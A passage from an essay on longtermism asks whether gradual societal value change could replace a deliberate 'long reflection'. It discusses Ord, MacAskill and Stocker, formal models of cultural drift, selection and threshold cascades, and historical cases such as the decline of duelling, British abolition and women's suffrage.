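# Gradual Value Change as a Substitute for a Long Reflection

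## The long reflection and the claim that it is unnecessary

The long reflection is a proposal about what humanity should do once it no longer runs a serious risk of destroying itself. Its best-known proponents, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, hold that people should then spend at least centuries working out what is valuable. Until people have a fair idea, they should take no large-scale, irreversible step, such as settling other star systems. The proposal belongs to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter a great deal to what people ought to do now.

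Values also change without a long reflection. In 1700 slavery was legal across much of the world, and today hardly anyone defends it, although humanity never convened to settle the question. Gradual value change is this kind of change, produced by ordinary politics, markets, culture and discussion. Some people think it can serve the purpose of a long reflection, making one unnecessary. Whether this "substitute view" is right depends on which functions of a long reflection gradual change is meant to replace.

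### What the proponents had in mind

MacAskill set out the idea of a long reflection in two podcast interviews in 2018. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the main passages, along with a definition from the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford. The agenda describes a period of "perhaps tens of thousands of years" in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value, possibly with improved mental abilities. It suggests that such a period might be warranted before an irreversible decision of immense importance, such as an attempt to spread to the stars. The institute's research questions include whether humanity faces, or is likely to face, a situation that calls for a long reflection, and how anyone would carry one out.

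Ord made the idea part of a larger plan in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction or in some other way, and puts the risk of one this century at about one in six. He argues that humanity should first reach existential security, a condition in which that risk is low and stays low, then reflect, and then act on its conclusions. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he explained that the first step is the urgent one, because later generations can work out what an ideal world would be, but only if this one gets them to safety.

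The long reflection has no agreed length. *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, lists figures ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's million years. MacAskill's most quoted figure is ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. He defended it by comparison with a person choosing a career. If civilisation may last for billions of years, spending 10,000 of them on reflection is like spending a few minutes on that choice. The arithmetic is loose, though this makes little difference to the argument. For a civilisation that lasts one billion years, the equivalent is about seven hours of an eighty-year life.

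Every version of the proposal puts settling space first among the things to postpone. MacAskill added any attempt to build civilisation in one particular way. He also thought it would be reckless to take the shortcut of telling obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, even though he has some sympathy for the view that there are moral facts to find. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Ord gave further examples: how to govern a growing number of planets, whether to let humans alter their bodies and ways of being in many different directions, and whether separate civilisations would need a constitution to keep them from war.

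When a reader worried that a long reflection would stop people from doing anything with long-term effects, MichaelA answered that the restraint covers only actions that might turn out to be major, irreversible mistakes. Ord would let people act before they finish reflecting, as long as they are confident enough in the broad shape of what they are aiming at before each bold step.

### Four jobs

The proposal combines four aims, and a substitute might manage some of them and fail at others.

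Proponents of the long reflection wanted first to find and correct moral errors. MacAskill argues from the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and cared deeply about ethics, yet defended slavery. If he could be so wrong, people today are probably making equally serious mistakes. The recent essay *For A Deep Reflection* applies this argument to space settlement. If people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago they might have taken segregation, and today they might take factory farming. Ord wanted a final answer to the question of which future is best. If there is no true answer, he wanted the one that people would converge on under ideal reflection, and if they would not converge, the best conciliation between the remaining views.

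They also wanted everyone to take part. MacAskill hoped that people with very different values would find a goal they could all support. An open invitation may not achieve this. The blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) points out that the people who turn up to a long reflection will be the reflective sort. After enough study, they may decide that anyone who disagrees has not reflected, and lose sympathy with everyone else.

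Ord proposed that humanity keep its options open during the long reflection by minimising lock-in, meaning that it should avoid permanently fixing its values or its course. He recognised that some options, such as deliberate extinction, close off all the others, which is a reason to make them hard to choose. He suggested a delay, or a large supermajority of the kind constitutions often require.

Finally, humanity was to choose the outcome. Ord argues that if humanity could think and act as a single agent, it would deal with immediate dangers, guard against future ones, and only then decide how to use its resources. He wants an agreement that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than a truce that reflects the current strength of rivals. He compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, but *Reading List Preview* asks whether humanity decided to have a Renaissance, or whether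 a group of artists and philosophers made it happen while the rest stumbled into it.

A proposal can meet one of these aims without meeting the others. MacAskill considered dividing the universe into ten billion shares, one for each person alive, and letting people trade them. He thought the result might be pretty good and everyone would have a part in it, but many owners might miss the correct moral view, if there is one. The obedient AI system that finds the right answer and carries it out would correct those errors but leave people with very little that they had chosen. A plain ban on leaving the solar system would only preserve options.

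### The substitute view as an argument

The substitute view usually appears in pieces. Put together, it runs like this:

1. What societies value changes anyway, through politics, markets, culture and discussion.
2. The change corrects moral errors often enough.
3. It counts people's views well enough.
4. When it goes wrong, people can undo the mistake.
5. A convened reflection, meaning one that somebody deliberately sets up with a mandate, participants and a procedure, would do no better or would cost more than it gained.

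Therefore nobody need convene one.

Few people dispute that values change, but this alone does not show that a long reflection is unnecessary, since values can change for the worse. Anyone who calls a change a correction must already have some moral knowledge to judge it by. Without that knowledge, according to *Reading List Preview*, there is "moral motion" and no way to tell whether it is progress. This problem is just as serious for people who hope to learn something from a long reflection.

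Much of the disagreement is over what counts as "often enough". That depends on how bad a moral mistake can be, and *For A Deep Reflection* argues that a single mistake can forfeit nearly all the value a civilisation could achieve. Suppose that pleasure is what matters, but a technically mature civilisation devotes itself to satisfying desires instead. It will satisfy a great many desires but produce very little pleasure, so most of the value within its reach never comes about. Readers who accept this argument will want a quicker and more reliable process than the one that took so long to turn against slavery, while those who think many different futures would be about equally good can accept slow and patchy correction.

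Even if people can undo their mistakes, they may not do so. Ord described to Wiblin and colleagues a civilisation that follows a bad path for millions of years and never turns back, though it could at any time. He does not class this as an existential catastrophe, since there is no moment at which the civilisation's potential disappears. It is still a failure, and reversibility alone does not prevent it.

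None of the five premises covers the aim that humanity should choose its future. A defender of the substitute view could answer that billions of people making their own decisions is all the choice anyone should want, or that if an outcome is good and still open to revision, the fact that nobody chose it as a whole doesn't make it worse. Each answer needs its own argument.

The strong version of the view holds that gradual change can fully replace a long reflection, so nobody should convene one now or later. It requires all five premises. A second version treats gradual change as a fallback, on which a long reflection might well be better, but nobody is likely to manage one, so the sensible course is to make ordinary politics and culture as good at learning as they can be. This version drops the fifth premise and needs only weaker forms of the others. A third version treats gradual change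 as a complement to convened reflection, with special bodies taking up particular questions while the rest of society keeps arguing and changing. A reader who replied to *For A Deep Reflection* came close to this position, favouring moral reflection in parallel with expansion into space but opposing reflection that would delay it much. The reader argued that long chains of reasoning go astray unless people check them against the world.

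Among current writers, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib come closest to the strong version. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), they want suitably adapted markets and democratic government to manage the far future, and they think longtermists underrate both. Defenders of step-by-step reform, such as the philosopher Karl Popper and the futurist Kevin Kelly, hold a similar view, since they distrust grand designs and prefer to solve the most urgent problems one by one. The economist Robin Hanson flatly rejects the long reflection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), but he does not trust gradual change either.

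### How much of the disagreement is real

Ord describes a much looser long reflection than MacAskill, whose ten billion debaters suggest a world that has stopped working. In *The Precipice* he wrote that "life and progress in most areas would not be put on hold", and he compared the reflection to the Renaissance, whose intellectual projects ran through several centuries and many fields. He told Fitch, "Many of us might have other projects to pursue", and described the reflection as a public conversation that people could join if they wished. He thinks this conversation has already begun among moral philosophers, authors and other public intellectuals. MichaelA doubts that MacAskill meant the ten billion literally, and suggests that the figure might include people who contribute indirectly by keeping the economy going.

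Later statements have loosened the idea further. *For A Deep Reflection* concedes that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years, and predicts that AI systems will compress the thinking into a much shorter time. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one candidate for a "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society can steer towards a near-best future.

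A person living through Ord's version of the long reflection might notice little difference from ordinary intellectual life, except that people would hold back from irreversible steps while the conversation ran, and the conversation would have to track the truth. Arden Koehler, one of his interviewers, asked whether it would end up looking like politics, with its tribes and bad arguments. Ord granted that present political discourse is very poor, and said people would have to try very hard to have a public conversation that met this standard. He hoped for a quiet stretch at the start, before anyone could act on the answers and so had a reason to fight over them.

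A defender of the substitute view can therefore accept nearly all of Ord's description. She has to deny only that anyone must organise the restraint or work deliberately to raise the standard of argument. The need for organised restraint is harder to deny, because a conversation can continue without anyone organising it, but a rule against settling other planets cannot. The restraint is also the part of Ord and MacAskill's position most open to objection.

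### Stocker's objection

In August 2020, Felix Stocker argued in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that humanity could not reach or sustain a long reflection without first making the decisions it is meant to examine.

Reaching the long reflection may require people to settle some of the questions it is meant to answer. Ord and MacAskill want existential risk close to zero before it begins. Nuclear war is the best understood of these risks, and its danger comes more from politics than from technology. Stocker thinks removing this risk would require a radically different political order, perhaps a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Whether to create such an order is the sort of question people were supposed to leave for the reflection. MacAskill also imagines that the people who reflect may have enhanced their own intellects, but whether humans should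 remake themselves in that way is another of those questions.

Sustaining the reflection raises the same problem. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and many of the people in them would have to give up gains of their own for descendants further from them than they are from the builders of the pyramids. Longer lifespans might help, but whether to extend them is one of the questions the reflection is meant to settle. If the first group to explore the galaxy would gain more than it lost by cutting the reflection short, it has a selfish reason to go early. Other groups can see this, so each expects someone to leave early, which makes waiting even less attractive. Stocker concludes that everyone would put the chance of completing the reflection at zero, and that only authoritarian institutions could prevent the collapse.

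He considers avoiding this problem by having an enormously powerful computer do the reflection quickly. But people would still have to build the computer, and they could set themselves on a bad course while building it.

Stocker also doubts that there is a single answer to discover. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that genuine goods can conflict, he notes that two thousand years have not reconciled classical and Christian ideals, and that even within the classical world Athens and Sparta prized incompatible things. The philosophers of the long reflection would also be influenced by their own society. Aristotle defended the slavery that his city depended on, and they might defend whatever had made their own period possible.

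The doubt about a single answer is the weakest objection, because Ord had already allowed for conciliation between the remaining views. The argument from racing goes too far when it arrives at zero, which follows only if some group can leave and nobody can stop it. MichaelA points out that humanity would need decent ways to stop dangerous action by a single party merely to survive until the reflection, so a world that got there would probably have them. But accepting this reply means conceding Stocker's main claim, because people would have taken the momentous step of building machinery strong enough to restrain every government and company on Earth before they reflected.

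Ord partly anticipated this. He saw a tension between securing humanity's future and keeping options open, and proposed locking in a few constraints to avoid larger lock-in. Preferably, later generations could overturn these constraints with great effort, as they can amend a constitution. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. The EA Forum entry *Long reflection* reports that some may draw a stronger conclusion from criticism like Stocker's, that if people must trade safety against open options at every point, it makes little sense to speak of two separate stages.

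Stocker's case gives the substitute view only limited support. If only a world government can end the threat of nuclear war, and a world government might be permanent, then people will have to decide through ordinary politics whether to create one, with or without a long reflection. That decision is the first place where the premise that people can undo their mistakes would fail. His argument is a reason not to wait for a safe and quiet period before thinking about such questions, and Ord himself allows that some ethical questions may be too urgent to leave until humanity is secure.

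## How values change: copying, selection, learning and pressure

Whether ordinary value change corrects moral errors depends on what drives it. A society that gives up a cruel practice because people have come to see the harm in it may well recognize its other moral errors too, but a practice that was dropped because it went out of fashion may come back into fashion later.

A society's values are what its members treat as good, permissible or wrong. They exist on three levels, and each can change without the others. Private convictions are what people think, whatever they say in public. Public norms are rules that people expect one another to keep, and breaking them brings disapproval or worse. Laws are rules that the state enforces.

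*Dueling, Conflicting Masculinities, and the Victorian Gentleman* (2017) describes a case in which a formal ban on challenges conflicted with the pressure to duel. In 1862 the British Army court-martialled Captain Arthur Robertson for conduct unbecoming an officer and a gentleman. A man had insulted him loudly in the entrance hall of his club, and Robertson had not challenged him to a duel. The army had banned challenges eighteen years earlier, but it still required officers to defend their reputations, and Robertson's fellow officers tried to hound him out of the regiment.

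Values can change at any of these levels because people copy one another, because people with some values do better than people with others, because people learn, or because they give in to pressure. Any of these processes can happen through cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different values take their place.

### Neutral copying

Genetic drift is a change in how common a gene is, caused by chance alone. *Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) applies the same mathematics to culture. In its model, newcomers replace the whole population each round, and the population's size stays fixed. Each newcomer copies a randomly chosen person from the previous round or, occasionally, invents something new. The model is "neutral" because no variant has an advantage over another.

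In a group of 100 people, 10 think it is wrong to eat meat. If nobody invents a new view, each newcomer has a 10 per cent chance of copying one of the 10, so the expected number in the next round is again 10. The actual number might be 7 or 13, and the next round then starts from there. Eventually it reaches 0 or 100 and stays there, because nobody is left to copy the other view from. Roch (2010) gives a short proof of the odds in *Fixation of a neutral mutation*. The expected number stays at 10, and the final number must be 0 or 100, so the view takes over with probability 10/100, or 0.10, and dies out with probability 0.90.

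Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare derive the average wait. For M people and a starting share y, it comes to this many rounds, where ln is the natural logarithm:

−2M [y ln y + (1 − y) ln(1 − y)]

With M = 100 and y = 0.1, the view either dies out or takes over after about 65 rounds on average. Dying out takes about 51 rounds on average, and taking over takes about 190. The calculation does not depend on whether eating meat is in fact wrong.

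The wait grows in proportion to the population, so for a million people it is about 650,000 rounds. Random copying can therefore change the values of a village or a sect fairly quickly, but not those of a nation, unless most people copy a small number of prominent figures.

With invention added, the model predicts that a few variants will become enormously popular while most stay rare. Bentley and colleagues found this pattern in American first names, in citations of patents, and in the decoration of pottery from a German valley settled about 7,000 years ago. Herzog, Bentley and Hahn (2004), in *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds*, found that the model also fitted fifty years of data on the popularity of dog breeds in the United States, apart from large swings in certain breeds. The choice of a name or a dog matters little, so these results are weak evidence about moral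 values. Even for pottery, Kandler and Shennan (2013) found that neutral copying did not adequately describe how decoration in early Neolithic central Europe changed over time. The model is most useful as a null hypothesis, which is how Bentley and colleagues recommend using it. Researchers can check whether blind copying could have produced a change before they credit it to reasoning.

### Selection

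A value can also spread because its holders win wars, earn more, raise more children or attract more imitators. The standard model is the replicator equation:

dx/dt = x (f − m)

Here x is the share of people who hold the value, f is the rate at which holders reproduce it in others, and m is the average rate for all the values in the population. The share grows when f is greater than m, and it grows faster when the gap is larger or when more people already hold the value.

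Suppose people who hold a value leave 1.05 successors each round for every one that others leave. If the value starts with 10 per cent of the population, it will pass half in about 45 rounds, whatever the population's size. Luck still matters in small groups. By a formula in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, the 5 per cent advantage raises the chance that such a value takes over a group of 100 from 0.10 to 0.63. As *Fixation of new alleles* explains for genes, a variant with a decent advantage can still vanish by bad luck while rare, but is almost certain to take over once moderately common.

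Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026) combine several routes in *Cultural Evolution*. In their theory, migration and economic change leave people with inherited traits that no longer suit their surroundings. The traits then change as parents pass on better-adapted ones, neighbours borrow from each other, and selection favours traits that help their holders thrive. The paper reports support for the theory's predictions in folklore, music and surveys of norms.

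Selection favours values that spread, whether or not they are right. The online essay *Value evolution* claims that every supposed moral advance caught on when it benefited those in power. Its main example is American slavery, which it says the northern states rejected because their short growing season made hired labour cheaper. Commenters pointed out that factories can use labour all year, so industry should have made slavery attractive in the North, and that most tropical colonies in the New World abolished slavery before the United States did. The essay's history is weak, but a change that looks like moral learning could still be only a response to changed costs, and anyone who calls it learning has to show that it was more than that.

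### Moral learning

Moral learning happens when people change their values because of reasons, evidence or experience that bear on those values. A landowner who frees his slaves because wages have fallen has responded only to evidence about his costs. If he frees them after hearing what they have suffered, he has learned something about slavery.

A toy model shows how learning differs from copying. Suppose that in each round 4 per cent of the people who reject a value think it through and adopt it, while 1 per cent of those who hold it think it through and drop it. The two flows balance when 80 per cent hold the value. After 45 rounds, a town that began at 10 per cent will reach 73 per cent, and a town that began at 90 per cent will fall to 81 per cent. Under neutral copying, the two towns would most likely have ended up with opposite values.

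The model would behave the same way if the 4 and the 1 came from a bias common to both towns instead of from good reasons. Agreement between groups is therefore evidence of learning only when the groups do not have the same biases and interests.

Values can also drift when people reason carefully. *Words as alleles* proves that word frequencies in a population of Bayesian learners, who update their beliefs by the rules of probability, can change exactly as gene frequencies do under genetic drift. These learners infer how often to use a word from how often other people use it, and nothing outside the group corrects them. By analogy, moral learning needs some input besides other people's opinions, such as experience of a policy or testimony from those it harms.

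*Value evolution* also questions whether anyone can tell moral progress from mere change, since a society always approves of its present values. One commenter replied that a visitor from ancient Rome would be more surprised than horrified that people manage without slavery, because Romans had accepted it as the only answer to a worse problem. Another answered that visitors from the past would be appalled to see women in authority over men. The first commenter has a point about practices that people tolerated for lack of an alternative, since finding an alternative is a clear case of learning, but the argument doesn't apply to values that people held for their own sake.

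### Pressure and cascades

People also act differently because of what others are doing. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the next, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person breaks the window and nobody follows. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

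If r(t) is the share of people who have joined by step t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. The process stops where F(r) = r. Strong feeling does not guarantee action. If all 100 people are waiting for one other person to start, nobody acts, even though they are on average far keener than the crowd that rioted.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such small differences. Someone with a threshold of 2 may occasionally act after seeing only one other person do so, which lets the chain continue past the gap. In either version of the model, nobody changes their mind about rioting. Granovetter took preferences as given, so a cascade can overturn a public norm without changing private convictions.

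The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one. In the model in *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989), people weigh the rewards of siding with the stronger party against the discomfort of betraying their own views. The stronger the opposition looks, the less someone has to dislike the government before they speak out. A government that most people dislike can therefore seem secure until some minor event makes the opposition look a little larger. A few people then speak out, which makes the opposition look larger still, and support for the government collapses.

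Kuran's main evidence is that well-informed people badly misjudged revolutions. Sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the movement against the Shah from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. These surprises fit Kuran's theory but do not prove it, because nobody had measured private opinion beforehand. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing Kuran's later book on the subject, regretted that the formal model played little part in the chapters on communism, caste and affirmative action.

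Kuran's model takes private preferences as fixed, so it can explain why people reveal hidden convictions when they do, but not how they formed them. A sudden change in what people say may be the last step in decades of private learning, or people may be rushing to follow one another. A norm that everyone obeys may also have few sincere supporters.

### Telling the processes apart

Value drift is a change in values that happens regardless of the reasons for or against them. Neutral copying always produces drift, and selection and pressure often do. Three observations help distinguish drift from moral learning.

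| Process | If incentives reverse | If new information arrives | In isolated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral copying | The value goes on wandering | No response | Groups end up apart, by chance |
| Selection | The change reverses, with a delay | A response only if it alters who prospers | Groups in similar conditions converge |
| Moral learning | The change largely survives | The value follows it | Groups with the same evidence converge |
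| Pressure | Public behaviour can flip; conviction stays | News about what others think counts most | Small differences send groups opposite ways |

No single test is enough to show that a change in values came from learning. A change can survive a reversal of incentives because people learned, or because they were only copying one another and incentives never mattered. Groups can agree because they share evidence or because they share an interest. The most informative comparison is between groups that have the same evidence but different incentives. Choosing which evidence counts takes some moral judgement, though less than knowing the right answer would.

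### The decline of duelling

English gentlemen fought duels over points of honour from the late sixteenth century until the last recorded duel in England, in 1852. Shoemaker (2002) recounts in *The taming of the duel* that the practice changed in London long before it ended. In his sample of sword duels, more than a fifth of the participants died. After pistols replaced swords late in the eighteenth century, the risk of death fell to roughly a third of that. Because pistols were becoming more accurate, he attributes the fall to new rules of combat and a growing dislike of bloodshed.

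The test of new information counts against the idea that duelling ended simply because gentlemen learned it was wrong. Francis Bacon attacked duelling in the reign of James I, and later critics kept arguing that it rested on a false idea of honour. More than two centuries passed between Bacon's attack and the last duel, so if gentlemen were learning, they learned slowly or from something other than argument. Shoemaker points to new ideals of politeness and to a view of honour as a matter of conscience. He also notes that newspapers and the courts gave men other ways to defend their reputations, which changed the incentives.

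In 1843 Lieutenant Munro killed his brother-in-law, Colonel Fawcett, in a duel. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the government refused Fawcett's widow a pension and removed Munro from his post, but planned no new law. History Answers' *England's Last Duel* explains that laws on violence, manslaughter and murder already covered duelling. The important change came in 1844, when the revised Articles of War banned army officers from sending or accepting challenges.

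Around 1860 public opinion partly reversed, as fears of a French invasion revived admiration for martial men. During Robertson's trial the *Morning Post* suggested that the abolition of duelling should have waited until something could replace it. The court acquitted Robertson, and duels did not return. Because the penalties for duelling were still in force, this is not clear evidence that opposition to duelling had outlasted the incentives behind it. Robertson himself had tried to arrange a duel in private.

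Differences between countries suggest that duelling did not decline only because people learned from arguments against it. It continued in France, Germany and Italy into the twentieth century, although critics there could use much the same arguments as critics elsewhere. In Russia, an 1894 decree required officers to accept challenges.

Pressure explains more of the pattern. When the politician Charles James Fox assured William Adam that he had meant no insult, Adam accepted this but said his friends were not satisfied, and the two men fought. Officers would not speak to colleagues who refused a challenge. Meanwhile, ordinary Londoners tried to stop duels. Several men bathing in the Serpentine once ran across Hyde Park to part two duellists, but arrived too late. The group whose approval sustained duelling was shrinking, and army officers made up a growing share of duellists. According to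 Historia, the public was outraged when Lord Cardigan, who had wounded another officer in a duel in 1840, escaped conviction on a technicality. Duelling lost its last strong supporters once the army began to punish challenges.

*Dueling, Conflicting Masculinities, and the Victorian Gentleman* disputes that opinion was ever that settled. It notes that pistol duels needed open, secluded ground anyway, so duellists who moved out of town were not necessarily hiding from disapproval. It also cites a nineteenth-century claim that aristocrats gave up duelling because shop assistants had started doing it, which would mean that the practice declined because it lost prestige.

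Pressure best explains when English duelling stopped, though learning probably supplied some of the disapproval that had built up beforehand. This is mixed evidence for the view that gradual value change can substitute for a long reflection. Duelling ended without an organised reflection on honour, but this took more than two centuries, and at the end the army had to change its rules. It is hard to tell how much of the disapproval came from learning, because that depends partly on what duellists privately thought, and men who lied to their families about their wounds are unlikely to have left a reliable record of that.

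## Abolition, women's suffrage and same-sex marriage

Duelling mostly harmed men who had agreed to fight, but the changes that people usually cite as moral progress corrected larger wrongs, done to people who had little power to stop them. Over about two centuries, many countries abolished slavery, gave women the vote and let same-sex couples marry, all without first holding anything like a long reflection. These are the best cases for the first two premises of the substitute view, that values change anyway and that the change corrects moral errors often enough.

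### The end of British slavery

In 1783 Quakers asked Parliament to end the slave trade, and Parliament dismissed the request. Four years later twelve people, nine of them Quakers, founded a society in London for the same purpose. In 1788 Manchester sent Parliament a petition with 10,639 names, more than a fifth of the town's population according to Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament*. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *British citizens campaign for the abolition of the slave trade, 1787-1807* gives a total of 60,000 to 100,000 signatures for that first petition drive. Many people also stopped buying sugar from slave plantations.

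The House of Commons rejected abolition of the slave trade in 1791, by 163 votes to 88. The next year campaigners sent in 519 petitions, 185 of them from Scotland, according to It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade*. New Internationalist's *Anti-slavery pioneers* (2007) counts more than 350,000 signatures, and other estimates reach 400,000. The Commons then voted for gradual abolition, but the House of Lords blocked it. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), a conservative backlash against the French Revolution then stalled the movement until persistent activists at home and resistance by enslaved people revived it. Parliament banned the trade in 1807.

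Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, put the Atlantic trade at more than 60,000 captives a year in the first decade of the nineteenth century, and British ships carried over half of all captives between 1791 and 1805. At those rates, British ships took roughly 450,000 people into slavery during the fifteen-year delay after the Lords refused, though other nations' ships would have taken some of them anyway.

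The 1807 Act left slavery in place. From 1823 campaigners pressed for better conditions in the colonies, and later for emancipation. In December 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rose in revolt under Samuel Sharpe, a Baptist deacon, and the colonial authorities killed several hundred of them. In 1833 about a fifth of British men over 15 signed petitions against slavery. Figueroa and Fouka also give this as a fifth of all adults, which would be about twice as many people. That year Parliament passed an Act that made enslaved people in the West Indies "apprentices", who still had to work for their former owners until they became fully free in 1838. The government paid the owners £20 million in compensation, about 5 per cent of Britain's GDP, but gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

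The signature counts are a poor measure of how many people rejected slavery. As many people petitioned in 1814 as in 1833, but the 1814 petitioners were asking Britain to stop France from resuming its slave trade. Huzzey, in *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning*, points out that even Caribbean slave owners could support that. Most of the original petitions are lost, some probably in the 1834 fire that destroyed the Palace of Westminster, so historians cannot check who signed. Huzzey traced 45 Plymouth men who called on the mayor to hold abolitionist meetings in 1814, 1826 and 1828. Most were professional men of high standing, and in the 1820s the town's campaigners asked for milder treatment of enslaved people and gradual abolition. Opinion elsewhere could be hostile. In 1792 journeymen carpenters in Liverpool, a slaving port, discussed pulling down abolitionists' houses if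 the trade ended, according to *The Breakthrough 1787–92*.

France reversed its abolition of slavery. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, the richest French colony, rose in 1791, and a French commissioner there proclaimed them free in 1793. The revolutionary government in Paris abolished slavery in all its colonies the following year. In 1802 Napoleon kept slavery in the colonies that Britain was handing back and restored it in Guadeloupe by force. He also sent an army to Saint-Domingue, where the former slaves defeated it and founded Haiti in 1804. Elsewhere in the French empire, slavery lasted until 1848.

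### Why Britain changed course

The historian Eric Williams gave the classic economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from the slave trade helped to pay for early British industry, but that the West Indies mattered less to the economy as industry grew. In his account, protecting colonial sugar from competition became expensive, and the planters lost their allies. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain abolished the trade against its own economic interest. In 1805 British colonies in the West Indies were producing more than half of the world's sugar. Figueroa and Fouka cite an estimate that Britain's campaign against slavery cost about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

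Drescher's figures make it hard to believe that Britain as a whole gained from abolition, but they do not rule out that particular groups had little to lose. To look for such groups, Figueroa and Fouka matched about 12,000 petitions to more than 9,000 parishes, and found that parishes sent more petitions as they industrialised. Because campaigning might go with prosperity, they estimated industrial growth from factors fixed long before, such as coal deposits and fifteenth-century water mills. Manufacturers were the largest occupational group among the signatories of an 1806 Manchester petition, one of the few whose signatures survive, and they signed earlier than others.

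Figueroa and Fouka then turned to the Members of Parliament who voted on emancipation in 1833, who had heard the same evidence but had different incentives. Slave owners opposed abolition and industrialists supported it, as their economic interests would predict, but those interests do not explain everything. Only 7 per cent of titled members had links to slave ownership, against 30 per cent of merchants, yet the merchants were fairly neutral while the titled members leaned against abolition (though not by a statistically significant margin). In their speeches, industrialists used more words about harm and fairness than other members did, even when they were not discussing slavery. Counting words is a crude way to measure values, and this working paper has not been peer reviewed. Still, Figueroa and Fouka make a good case that neither economic interest nor moral conviction explains the votes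 on its own.

On this account, industrialists already held values hostile to slavery, and the growth of industry gave them the means to act. This is close to selection, since a value gained influence because the people who held it grew richer. It is less encouraging for the substitute view than it first appears, because if another industry had made a different group rich, that group's values would have gained influence instead.

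In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown discusses why the British abolition campaign began in the late 1780s and not earlier. He argues that the American Revolution and its aftermath created the circumstances for it. Britain had lost a war in which both sides argued about liberty, and abolition became one way for Britons to restore their "moral capital", according to the Revolution 250 Podcast's summary of Brown's book *Moral Capital*. Disapproval of slavery was older than the movement. Brown explains why people started to act on it, and a motive he describes, concern for the nation's reputation, is a kind of pressure.

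In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill draws on Brown's work to argue that abolition was contingent, meaning that it could easily not have happened. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that interviewed Brown on its podcast, gives the main argument. Many civilisations kept slaves, and enslaved people often resisted, but a lasting movement to ban slavery arose only once. If abolition had been bound to happen, several societies should have started such movements independently.

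This argument is suggestive, but we would also expect a single occurrence if abolition needed conditions that arose only once, such as industrial growth combined with a free press and an elected parliament. After 1807 the British navy also suppressed other countries' slave trades, so nobody can know which of those countries would have abolished slavery on their own. MacAskill's view casts doubt on the second premise even if it is uncertain. If there was a fair chance that slavery would have survived into the industrial age, gradual change corrected the error partly by luck.

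### Votes for women

New Zealand was the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. The campaign grew out of the temperance movement, whose members wanted women's votes to help them restrict alcohol. Kate Sheppard, who led the campaign, organised a series of petitions that brought the question to a vote. The 1893 petition had nearly 32,000 signatures, almost a quarter of the country's adult women of European descent. That September the upper house of parliament passed the bill by 20 votes to 18. It passed that year because two members who had opposed women's suffrage voted for it, angry at the premier's attempts to interfere.

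In the United States, campaigners worked for more than seventy years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 first called for women's suffrage. Western territories and states were the first to let women vote, starting with Wyoming in 1869. Some suffragists lobbied state by state, while others picketed the White House and went to prison. President Woodrow Wilson, who had long held back, called suffrage a war measure in 1918, and Congress approved the Nineteenth Amendment in 1919. Tennessee provided the final ratification needed in August 1920, after a young legislator named Harry Burn changed sides because of a letter from his mother. Southern states kept most black women from voting, as they did black men, until the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

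The war can't be the whole explanation, since New Zealand gave women the vote in peacetime. It is a popular one because women's wartime work made it hard to keep claiming that they were unfit for public life. Switzerland, which was neutral in both world wars, is more instructive. Only a referendum could give women the vote in national elections there, and only men could vote in it. They rejected women's suffrage by 67 per cent to 33 in February 1959 and accepted it by 66 per cent to 34 in February 1971.

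Cohort replacement alone could not have produced this swing. Twelve years is about a quarter of an adult life, so about a quarter of the electorate was new in 1971. Even if every new voter had voted yes and replaced a man who had voted no, the yes vote would have risen only from 33 per cent to about 57 per cent. Turnout was lower in 1971, and some opponents may have stayed at home, but many men must have changed their votes.

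In the meantime, several cantons, the states of the Swiss federation, had given women the vote in their own elections, so men elsewhere could see that nothing terrible followed. The government also wanted to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with an exemption for its treatment of women, which led to protests, including a march on Bern in 1969. The cantons' experience was evidence about whether women should have the vote, whereas the dispute over the convention was an embarrassment, and the referendum result doesn't show how much each mattered. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men kept refusing to let women vote in cantonal affairs until the Federal Supreme Court overruled them in 1990.

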